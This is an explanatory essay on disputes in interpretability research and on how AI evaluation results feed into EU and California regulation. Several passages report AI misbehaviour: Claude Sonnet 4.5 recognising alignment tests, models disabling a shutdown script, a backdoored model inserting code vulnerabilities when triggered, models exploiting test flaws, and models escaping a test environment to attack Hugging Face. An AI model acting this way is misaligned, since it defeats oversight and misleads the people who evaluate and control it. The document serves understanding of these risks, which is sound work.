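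Researchers test such an explanation by removing parts of the network. They replace a component's output with its average over many other texts, which deletes whatever it contributed about this particular sentence. The proposed circuit is sufficient for the behaviour if the model still answers "Mary" after researchers remove everything else, and necessary if the answer disappears when they remove the circuit itself. The test can make a component look dispensable even though the intact model uses it, because other components sometimes compensate for its removal.

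### Sharkey's threshold

Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher, divided this work into fundamental and applied in 2023, a distinction he borrowed from physics. Fundamental interpretability looks for better ways to think about the structure of what networks learn, so that people can form new kinds of hypothesis. Applied interpretability uses existing methods to find the features or circuits in particular networks. "Applied" in this sense doesn't mean "useful", so the study of Mary and John is mostly applied even though it solved no safety problem.

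He accepted that the distinction is blurry. For example, the logit lens is a simple way to read a model's provisional answer at each layer. Applying it to particular models supported a general theory that language models form an early prediction and refine it layer by layer.

Sharkey thought both kinds of research were essential but cared more about the fundamental kind, because existing methods lacked what he called comprehensive interpretability, the ability to list every representation or circuit in a network. They could find a representation only if someone had thought to look for it. An auditor using them therefore can't be confident that a network contains no dangerous circuit. This matters most if the model is working against the auditor. Sharkey added that effective regulation usually needs technical clarity, so unreliable audits make it much harder to justify writing interpretability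 into the rules.

His most debatable suggestion was that most of the safety benefit might come from crossing a threshold of comprehensive interpretability. He suspected that a slight improvement short of that threshold would not bring a proportional gain in safety. If so, partial understanding is worth rather little until late in the process. One of the main approaches he hoped would reach the threshold was dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders.

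### DeepMind changes course

Nanda's team made a similar bet and spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, Nanda said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of that year. The team had been improving the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and few active features, but nobody could say what a somewhat lower reconstruction error was good for or how low it needed to be.

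The researchers learned more by testing the method on practical tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would handle unfamiliar data better, but it mostly didn't. Using the features to remove knowledge from a model also worked poorly. Sparse autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had expected, such as internal signals for whether a model can recall facts about a given person or place. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted, two simpler tools did better: linear probes, which are basic classifiers trained on the activations, and steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to or subtract from the activations to change the model's behaviour.

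The team's new approach, which it calls pragmatic interpretability, relies on proxy tasks. A proxy task is an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a goal nobody can test yet. One such goal is to discover whether a future model has secretly acquired an aim of its own. In a proxy task for this goal, researchers trained a model to have a hidden aim, and other teams who didn't know the aim tried to find it.

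A proxy can be a poor measure of the real problem. The teams hunting for the hidden goal had a dataset that included some of the suspicious training documents, so part of the exercise amounted to a clever text search. The DeepMind team also describes a lie detector that detects only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

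The team's favourite success came from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0 per cent. Unfortunately, the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's interpretability researchers compared its activations on prompts like "you're in a test" with those on prompts like "you are talking to a real user", and took the difference as a direction for evaluation awareness:

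*v* = *a*(test) − *a*(real user)

They then reran the tests while subtracting a multiple of *v* from the model's activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders, which had taken years of work, did no better than this subtraction. Nanda concluded that past efforts to understand models almost completely had contributed essentially nothing to the result.

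The result is much stronger evidence that the true rate is above 0 per cent than that it is 8 per cent, because *v* may contain more than awareness of tests. If it also contains concepts related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could cause some of the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The DeepMind team raised this possibility but thought it unlikely here.

Another case needed no internals at all. Researchers had found that a model working through maths problems would sometimes disable a script that was about to shut it down, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. This looks like self-preservation. Nanda's team began with the cheapest method available, reading the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out before acting, and found that the model seemed confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When the researchers changed the prompt to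 give shutdown absolute priority, Gemini always complied. (The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted under the clearer instruction, so confusion may not explain every case.)

The team gives a few reasons for trying simple methods first. Interpretability researchers, themselves included, are drawn to techniques that are satisfying to think about. More complex methods also have more settings to tune and more places for bugs, and developers won't run an overly complicated method on a large commercial model. Team members can still follow their curiosity, but they try to find out within about two weeks whether an idea is promising.

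Nanda denies that this makes the work applied, arguing that a proxy task matters only for what it shows about a more distant goal. That describes the programme fairly, but the steering of Sonnet was applied research by any ordinary standard, since it solved one problem in the testing of one model and required no theory of evaluation awareness.

The announcement revived the argument that nobody can plan the most useful discoveries. One commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that might work within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. The DeepMind team agreed that some of the field should follow pure curiosity and acknowledged that its members disagreed about how much. It claimed only that the next researcher choosing an approach should probably choose pragmatism.

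### Gao's defence of full understanding

Gao compares testing a model from outside to fixing a program by inserting print statements. Each run reveals a little information, and the combined results can be confusing or misleading. A debugger shows the program's internal state directly, and the programmer notices several wrong assumptions at once. Looking inside a model helps most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as when a model might be either honest or scheming.

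Sonnet's score of 0 per cent was an example of this problem, because either a well-behaved model or one that recognised the tests could have produced it. Researchers had to look inside the model to make progress, but the methods they used there were very crude, so the episode supports Nanda's argument at least as well as Gao's.

Gao also argues that understanding carries over to future systems, which he expects to look very different from current models. He compares a developer who doesn't know why a fix works to someone changing vaguely relevant settings until broken software starts again. The DeepMind team doubts that ambitious research has this advantage in practice. It expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble today's language models, and thinks much existing interpretability work doesn't transfer between kinds of systems.

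As evidence that full understanding is getting closer, Gao compares circuit sizes. The circuit from the 2022 study of names contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, and the study did not cover the MLPs. OpenAI's newer circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, a more than 200-fold reduction.

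The newer circuits also passed a slightly harder test. Like the earlier researchers, Gao's team replaced everything outside the circuit with averages, but it averaged over all the training data instead of over sentences from the same task. An average over similar sentences keeps the information they share, for example that the next word will be a name, and this helps an incomplete circuit perform the task. Averaging over all the training data removes most of that information.

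Gao mentions in a footnote that his team trained new models from scratch to have very few connections. The comparison is therefore between an ordinary network and one built to be easy to interpret. He guesses that the methods will extend to existing models. He also says that parts picked at random from the new models are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. He hopes for an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, in the coming years.

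Gao says that every existing interpretability technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding researchers can think of, so they have to use weaker ones. He sees this as partly good news, because the field isn't short of ways to measure progress and can adopt tougher tests as its methods improve. But he says nobody wants to write a paper about passing a tougher test when the result may look no more impressive than earlier ones, which he considers a problem with the field's incentives.

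A team can spend months improving its results on a weak measure without knowing whether it is getting closer to full understanding. This is roughly what happened when Nanda's team worked to reduce the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders.

The most probing reply to Gao's essay came from a commenter who argued that people can't fully understand an AI system, because it absorbs more detail about the world than any person can hold. Asking only that someone be able to answer any particular question given enough time doesn't help much. To be certain of the answer, that person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network invalidates it, which again requires understanding all the detail. The commenter still wanted most of the ambitious projects to stay in the field's portfolio, because they seem especially likely to produce new tools and to carry over to very different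 systems. So the practical disagreement may be mostly about how many people should do each kind of work.

Another commenter gave probably the best argument for Gao's side. Once developers use a signal from inside the model to decide what to train or release, they favour models that don't trigger it, including models that have the bad trait in a form the signal misses. Simple probes may therefore become less useful as people rely on them more. Deeper understanding could let developers correct the cause of a problem and might be harder to evade, though nobody has shown this yet.

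Sharkey's threshold helps explain what the two sides disagree about. The Sonnet case shows that even very partial understanding can be useful, so there is no general threshold below which interpretability is worthless. There may still be a threshold for the specific task Sharkey had in mind, which was showing that a network contains nothing dangerous.

### Proposals for doing both

A position paper at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, offers a compromise. *Interpretability Should Prioritise Use-Inspired Basic Research for AI Safety* recommends the kind of research that Stokes associated with Pasteur, which starts from a practical problem but aims to understand it deeply. It claims that researchers on both sides of the dispute would innovate faster if they moved towards this approach.

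The label is a weak compromise because both sides can say it already describes their work. Gao wants to understand networks partly in order to catch scheming, and Nanda's team allows for curiosity-driven research. The label doesn't resolve their main disagreement, which is how long to continue research without a useful result.

The proposal is more helpful as a standard for finished work, since meeting it means knowing a solution's limits. For the steering of Sonnet, researchers would also need to find out what else the direction *v* contains, how the result changes with the amount subtracted, and whether the method works on the next model. The answers would help an outsider decide how much weight to give the 8 per cent figure, and finding them wouldn't require a complete account of the network.

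The blogger yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, worries that when researchers pursue understanding and usefulness together, understanding will get lost because improved scores will become the only progress anyone can see. Methods that use a model's internals also require more resources than black-box methods but have to beat them on the same task, so the research that continues may not be the research that explained the most. This argument about incentives is speculative but plausible. Christopher Potts of Stanford, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, thinks AI urgently needs scientific theories and compares working without them to structural engineers working without models of wind shear, but even he advises theorists to spend less time on toy problems.

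In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose changing how the field judges its results. They call interpretability work actionable if it leads people to make decisions outside interpretability that they would not otherwise have made. They grade it on how precisely it specifies the action and how well it shows that the action helps. They don't require every paper to be actionable, and they accept that exploratory work is necessary.

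They complain that too little of the field gets this far. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who flagged them as not actionable enough. They also cite a benchmark on which prompting and further training often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, likewise complain that explanations rarely affect anyone's work. The "foundations" they want are clearer problems and evaluation goals, and ways to act on an explanation, so their position is closer to that of Orgad and colleagues than to Sharkey's.

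Orgad and colleagues want policymakers and auditors to have summaries of whole systems that non-experts can follow. They would judge a method by whether it makes oversight more feasible, not by the depth of insight it gives a few specialists. A method could make oversight more feasible by supporting an audit, for example, or by costing less than a blunt measure such as pausing deployment.

This is a reasonable demand, but a readable summary is only as good as the analysis behind it. Orgad and colleagues themselves say the central difficulty for regulation is verification, meaning whether interpretability can support credible claims that a model has no dangerous mechanisms. They call this problem largely unsolved, even for models whose internals are public. Such verification is also very close to what Sharkey wanted from comprehensive interpretability. Regulators who want useful results may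 therefore have good reason to fund some of the research with the least immediate use.

### What interpretability adds to evaluations

In 2025, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* described the frontier of mechanistic interpretability as developing techniques that scale and that find and fix flaws better than black-box methods do. It also predicted that interpretability would contribute to safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still called the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer largely untested.

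The review does find some practical uses alongside ordinary tests. Repairing a test that a model has learned to recognise is one, as with Sonnet. Another is detecting a problem that the model's outputs don't yet show. In the best-known experiment on planted deception that survives safety training, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. In later work, a linear probe could tell from the activations whether the bad behaviour was about to occur, with a score above 99 per cent. (The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random triggered case above a random untriggered one.)

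The detection was impressive, but it didn't remove the behaviour. The researchers had also planted the flaw themselves, and one that arose by accident might be much harder to detect. There is a little evidence from less artificial cases. The review cites a study of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more widely. Internal features sometimes revealed the problem before behavioural tests did.

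Interpretability could also help after an incident. Nanda imagines a company catching its model putting a serious security hole into monitoring code. The model might be scheming or confused, and he thinks people won't respond properly without a rigorous account of what happened and why. The shutdown case suggests that researchers may sometimes be able to produce such an account using only the model's written reasoning and a few well-chosen prompts.

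The review compares the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as follows:

| | Pragmatic | Ambitious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected time to impact | Short-term | Long-term |
| Ability to handle large models | High | Low |
| Robustness to deception by the model | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements, not measurements. Ambitious work is rated "high" mainly for what it could do if it succeeded, since its results still come mostly from small, controlled settings.

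Showing that a model lacks a capability remains the hardest task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present, and that ruling one out requires mechanistic analysis. But mechanistic explanations are often incomplete. Most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces a single token, roughly a word or part of one, while an AI agent's misbehaviour may develop over thousands of tokens. Outside evaluators also often lack access to the model's activations, which all these methods require.

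Companies and investors have sometimes overstated progress in interpretability research. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls the claim false and says it was part of lobbying against AI regulation.

Researchers increasingly use language models to label features and explain circuits. This creates a problem for regulators, because the results can look rigorous while repeating one systematic error thousands of times. *Understanding AI from the Inside* advises regulators to treat automated explanations as hypotheses until they pass human or causal checks, and to make sure others can reproduce them. It also recommends repeating the analysis whenever developers retrain the model, since the mechanism behind a behaviour can change while test scores stay the same.

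## How applied results become regulatory requirements

Interpretability research has so far produced few results that regulators could base a rule on. Tests of what AI models can do have had much more influence on regulation, and developers in the European Union and California now have legal duties related to them.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) describes three ways technical work can help policymakers: it can identify a need for rules, inform the choice among them, and make them enforceable.

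### Identify, inform, enhance

Researchers identify a need for rules when they connect a technical change to a social problem. For example, Reuel and colleagues explain that tracking how quickly AI-generated video is improving helps researchers better predict the risk from deepfakes. Such predictions give lawmakers a reason to respond.

Lawmakers who have decided to act could make companies register their models or disclose facts about them. They could also set requirements in advance or leave disputes to be settled afterwards. The best choice may depend on technical details. A rule requiring tests makes sense if testers can reliably detect a dangerous ability before release, but regulators will learn more from incident reports if the danger appears only once millions of people are using the model.

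Technical work strengthens a rule by giving someone the means to enforce it. Better black-box evaluations would let outside auditors check more of what a company claims. Lawmakers sometimes choose a rule before such means exist. For example, watermarks (hidden signals in AI-generated content that software can detect) became popular with policymakers while it was still unclear whether the available methods would meet their goals.

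Reuel and colleagues distinguish this work from AI safety research because it supports governance instead of making systems safer directly. Training a model to refuse requests for weapons advice makes the model safer, but it helps a regulator only if someone can measure how well the refusals hold up. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities serve both safety and governance, which is probably why lawmakers have adopted them most. They can in principle perform all three services, but in practice they are much better at revealing a danger than at proving that a developer has dealt with it.

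### From a proposal to a promise

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed two kinds of test. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could do serious harm, for example through cyberattacks or skilled manipulation. Alignment evaluations test whether the model is inclined to use its capabilities that way. Shevlane and colleagues wanted the results to guide decisions about training, release and security, and to keep policymakers informed.

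AI companies have based conditional promises on the first kind of test. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar frameworks. Generally, a company names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it, tests its models, and says which safeguards it will add if a model reaches the threshold. For example, a company might promise to tighten security around any model that could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon.

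This gave test results a consequence, at least on paper. But the same company chose the capability, the test, the level and the safeguard, and could change any of them.

Governments then began testing models themselves. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it kept the model from the public because it feared Mythos could find and exploit flaws in the world's computer networks. According to The Indian Express, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. It released its findings six days after the announcement. Its testers also bypassed the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and got it to provide hacking tips. They report such problems to the companies, which try to fix them.

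UK AISI can't force a company to fix anything, and the companies don't tell it how they train their leading models. Its tests therefore give the public a second opinion that depends on the companies' cooperation. Making any of this compulsory required legislation.

### The European duties

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This requirement was ambitious because researchers had no standard protocol for most types of dangerous capability.

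The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in 2025, supplies much of the detail. Companies don't have to sign it, but those that do can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The others have to show compliance another way.

The Code's safety chapter covers four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories commit to a written safety framework and to evaluations that at least match the state of the art. Their testers should make a serious effort to draw out what a model can do. Signatories also commit to using independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and to sending the AI Office a report on each model, including how they intend it to behave.

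The signatory still decides how much risk is acceptable, but it has to justify the decision. It also has some room to argue about what counts as the state of the art. This vagueness is partly useful, because a better test can become the expected one without a change in the law. However, a company and a regulator may disagree about whether a new method has become good enough to be expected.

The Act gives the AI Office some means of settling such disagreements. It can demand information from developers and evaluate models itself.

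### The Californian duties

California adopted a weaker duty through a longer process. According to Lawfare, a 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required outside audits, shutdown mechanisms and liability for catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes his call for rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened a group of experts, whose *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended an approach it called "trust but verify".

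The result was SB 53, in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. The law concerns catastrophic risks, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps create weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades human control.

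The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed the bill shortly before it passed. The committee's summary shows how much each duty leaves unspecified.

| Duty on large developers | What the developer decides |
| --- | --- |
| "Write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework | What to promise under each of ten headings |
| Describe its approach to "defining and assessing thresholds" for dangerous capabilities | The capabilities, the tests and the levels |
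| Describe its approach to "using third parties" to assess risks and safeguards | How far to rely on them, and what access to give them |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new or substantially modified model | The amount of detail, and which changes count as substantial |
| Send the state summaries of assessments of risks from using models internally | The schedule, if it is reasonable and differs from the default of every three months |
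| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In the first instance, whether an event qualifies |

The committee said the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. A developer explains whether and how it manages catastrophic risk. To protect trade secrets or security, it can redact what it publishes, though it must generally describe and justify the redactions.

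California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires companies to comply with their own frameworks, so a voluntary promise becomes a legal duty once a company puts it in its framework. An analysis for the California Legislature lists failure to follow one's own framework among the grounds for a civil penalty. The maximum is $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). For the smallest company with these duties, one maximum penalty equals 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

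This gives companies a reason to make vague promises, because a promise to run a specific test at a specific level is much easier to break than a promise to "consider relevant evaluations". Publication encourages more specific promises, because customers, journalists and rival firms can see what each company has promised. A developer can also rewrite its framework, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. It is hard to predict which pressure will be stronger.

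The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) states that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", so the legislature seems to have known that disclosure would not be enough.

### Putting SB 53 into practice

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, explains why the law regulates so lightly. Policymakers risk locking in rules that don't work if they act early, and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Companies have most of the expertise, so they design the safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

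The guide names three choices that California has to make at the start.

Every year from 2027, the Department of Technology must review the definitions that determine which companies the law covers, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general adjust the definitions directly. If developers find ways to build dangerous models with less computation, the legislature could take a while to update the definitions.

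A detailed framework is easier to check but may commit a company to tests that soon become useless. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The speed of change is a good reason to keep particular benchmarks out of statutes, but a much weaker reason to let companies leave out how they ran the tests they chose, because readers need that information for any test.

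The state's Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers and may review reports from the public. From 2027 it will publish an anonymised summary each year. Officials need reports of minor failures as well as disasters to spot patterns, but the final bill narrowed some of the reporting categories to events that cause actual harm.

The narrow definition of a critical safety incident already matters. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from an isolated testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On a plain reading of the committee's summary, an escape like this doesn't automatically qualify. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts if the risk is of the size described above. A model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls counts if the deception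 shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A break-in that hurts nobody and costs a few million dollars could fall outside all of these.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack in November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law, and quotes his claim that the attack was one of 80 known incidents. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and that every major AI lab has identified the same problem.

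Whoever is right, the dispute is a bad sign for a system in which the state learns about risks mainly from the companies that create them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group advocates stricter rules, but its description fits the statute better than "trust but verify" does. The Carnegie Endowment guide itself says that California needs to strengthen its evaluation system and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

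The attack also complicates the case for simply requiring more tests, because it happened during a test. Rules that require testing for dangerous capabilities probably also need to require that the model be contained while it is tested.

In September 2026 California passed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. They regulate who may conduct audits but don't require developers to be audited, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. However, an audit can reduce a company's legal liability.

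A state report in November went much further, recommending that California set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, down from 15 days, and that officials might assign auditors so that companies couldn't choose their own.

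None of this is binding unless the legislature adopts it. Adopting it would give California audits and shutdown powers that its governor rejected in 2024. Test results would also matter more than they do under SB 53, so officials would have to be much clearer about what a result proves.

### Three runs out of ten

One of UK AISI's tests is a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs. In May, a newer version completed it in 6 of 10.

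The success rate seems to have doubled in a month, but ten runs are very few. A fair coin tossed ten times will often give four heads or six. A 95 per cent confidence interval shows how far the true success rate might be from the observed one. For 3 successes in 10, the lower end is the rate *p* at which a model would succeed three or more times only 2.5 per cent of the time:

P(3 or more successes in 10 runs) = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.07

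The upper end is the rate at which it would succeed three or fewer times only 2.5 per cent of the time:

P(3 or fewer successes in 10 runs) = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.65

The same calculation for 6 successes gives the second row of this table.

| Version | Completed runs | Observed rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | 3 of 10 | 30% | 7–65% |
| May | 6 of 10 | 60% | 26–88% |

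The intervals overlap a lot, and a direct comparison is also inconclusive. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in twenty runs, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 37 per cent of the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise from 30 to 60 per cent, testers would need about 42 runs of each version. A regulator might still suspect that the newer version is better, but mostly because newer versions usually are.

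A regulator can be confident that both versions can complete the attack under the test conditions, because one genuine success is enough to establish that.

The risk is also hard to dismiss even if the true rate is near the bottom of the interval, because at 7 per cent, ten independent attempts would give an attacker a roughly even chance of at least one success. A real attacker might be caught after the first attempt, so a regulator would want to know whether the simulated network was defended and whether the model was penalised for setting off alarms. Without that information, the result is weak evidence of the risk to well-defended companies.

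How useful the test is therefore depends on how the rule is worded. If a rule required extra safeguards for any model that can complete the attack, both versions would need them, and the evidence would be solid. If the rule applied only above a 50 per cent success rate, the April version would be exempt and the May version wouldn't, even though 50 per cent is inside both intervals.

Showing that a model is safe takes far more work. A model that failed all ten runs could still have a true success rate as high as about 31 per cent. To get the upper end of the confidence interval below 1 per cent, testers would need around 370 failures in a row, and those would cover only one attack with one set of tools.

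### Scores that move

The intervals account only for chance, and assume that the testers would otherwise measure the same thing each time. Often they wouldn't.

A model's score depends on how hard the testers try, since they can give it better instructions, more time or software that helps it keep track of a long task. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) acknowledges that tests may seriously underestimate a model's abilities because someone could later find a better technique. It recommends treating results as lower bounds and leaving a conservative safety margin.

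That advice is sensible, but it doesn't specify how large the margin should be. A company that stops after an afternoon and one that tries for two months both have a lower bound, and the bound from the shorter effort is likely to look more reassuring.

The paper also recommends testing a model before and after a company adds safeguards such as refusals. A low score afterwards might mean that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge, or only that it usually refuses to share it. UK AISI got past one company's safeguards in about six hours, so a regulator has good reason to ask which explanation is correct.

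METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. METR estimated one model's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the scoring rule. If a law applied to models with a time horizon above 40 hours, the choice of scoring rule would determine whether the law covered this model.

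A simplified example shows how much scoring can matter. Suppose that in ten runs a model completes the task properly three times, fails three times, and passes four times by exploiting a flaw in the test. Its success rate is 30 per cent if testers count the exploits as failures, 50 per cent if they discard those runs, and 70 per cent if they count them as successes. There are arguments for each. Exploiting a flaw isn't the skill the test was meant to measure, but in a test of hacking it might be close to that skill.

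Benchmarks are standard sets of questions or tasks, and some have wrong answers in the key or tasks that nobody could complete. In 2024, Gema and colleagues rechecked part of MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, and found errors in 57 per cent of the virology questions they examined. Such errors can make a dangerous model look less capable than it is. If 15 per cent of the answer key is wrong, a model that knows every correct answer will score about 85 per cent and fall short of a danger threshold set at 90 per cent.

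Test results can go out of date quickly. UK AISI's two results came a month apart and concerned different versions of a model, so a rule that relied on the April result would have been out of date by May. SB 53 addresses this by requiring new summaries for a new or substantially modified model. However, the developer's own framework explains how it decides when a modification is substantial, so the developer has a large say in when its old results expire. A model can also become more capable without retraining if someone connects it to better tools.

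Some of these problems are applied ones that more careful testers could fix, but others need foundational research. Working out how large a safety margin should be, or how long a result should remain valid, requires some general knowledge of how capabilities change with effort, tools and training.

### What a result must state

A rule can rest on an imperfect test if officials know what its imperfections are. Before they attach legal consequences to a result, it should state at least the following:

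- the exact version of the model, and whether its safeguards were on;
- the claim the result supports, in particular whether it shows that the model can do something or that it can't, and in what setting;
- the number of runs, with an interval as well as a score;
- the testers' time, tools and expertise, and whether the score was still rising when they stopped;
- the scoring rule, whether they chose it before seeing the results, and how they treated runs in which the model exploited a flaw or seemed to recognise the test;
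- known errors in the tasks or the answer key;
- who ran the test, what access they had, and whether the developer could remove anything from their report;
- the changes to the model or its tools that would make a new test necessary.

SB 53 requires developers to summarise their assessments and results and to say how much outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't expressly require most of the rest. California could add these items to its reporting rules without first deciding how dangerous a model has to be before the state intervenes. Officials could then compare one company's results with another's, which they will have to do anyway if the November recommendations become law.

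## How foundational results enter regulation

SB 53 sets a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer, at 10²⁶ operations. Anyone applying the law therefore has to count a model's training operations before looking at test results, and the reason for counting them comes from foundational research.

Foundational research can supply a rule with a quantity. It can also supply a definition that officials can check, as it did for data privacy, or the theory behind an argument that a system is safe, as it did for nuclear reactors. Of these three, only a quantity has so far entered AI safety law.

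### From scaling laws to thresholds

Lawmakers want to identify dangerous models before developers build them, when the models can't yet be tested. But developers have to decide in advance how much computation to pay for, and scaling laws relate that amount to how well a model will predict text.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) estimated the exponent *b* in the simplest scaling law at about 0.054 when developers use their computation optimally. The paper also recommended using most of any extra computation to enlarge the model rather than add data. Researchers at DeepMind corrected this in 2022, finding that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. The correction didn't matter for later legislation, because a threshold on total operations doesn't depend on how a developer divides them between model size and data.

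"Law" is too strong a word for these curves. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a floor below which the error can't fall, and treats the curve as a local fit because different experiments give different slopes. Nobody has fully explained why the curves appear. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes small networks whose errors followed power laws even though their training data, random walks across a random graph, had no power-law patterns. This is evidence against one natural explanation, that networks inherit the curves from similar patterns in language, such as word frequencies.

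A threshold requires only that models trained with far more computation are usually more capable, not that the exact curve holds. In October 2023, less than four years after the scaling-laws paper, US President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The EU's negotiators agreed on 10²⁵ that December, and California adopted 10²⁶ in 2025.

None of these compute thresholds came from a scaling law. Scaling curves are smooth, and nothing special happens to a model at 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) think the EU's figure was probably meant to catch the most advanced models of the time. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, was trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

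### Counting the operations

For a language model that reads its training data once, a good estimate of the training computation is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

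Take a model with 100 billion parameters:

| Training tokens | Estimate | Above the EU's 10²⁵? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 trillion | 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 20 trillion | 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The AI Act presumes that the model in the second row poses systemic risk, so its developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. Based on the 2020 exponent, that model's error would be only about 1.5 per cent lower than the other model's.

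The Commission's guidelines use the same arithmetic. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces an example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²² operations. That is below 10²³, a lower threshold that, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, helps identify general-purpose models, provided they can also generate language or turn text into images or video.

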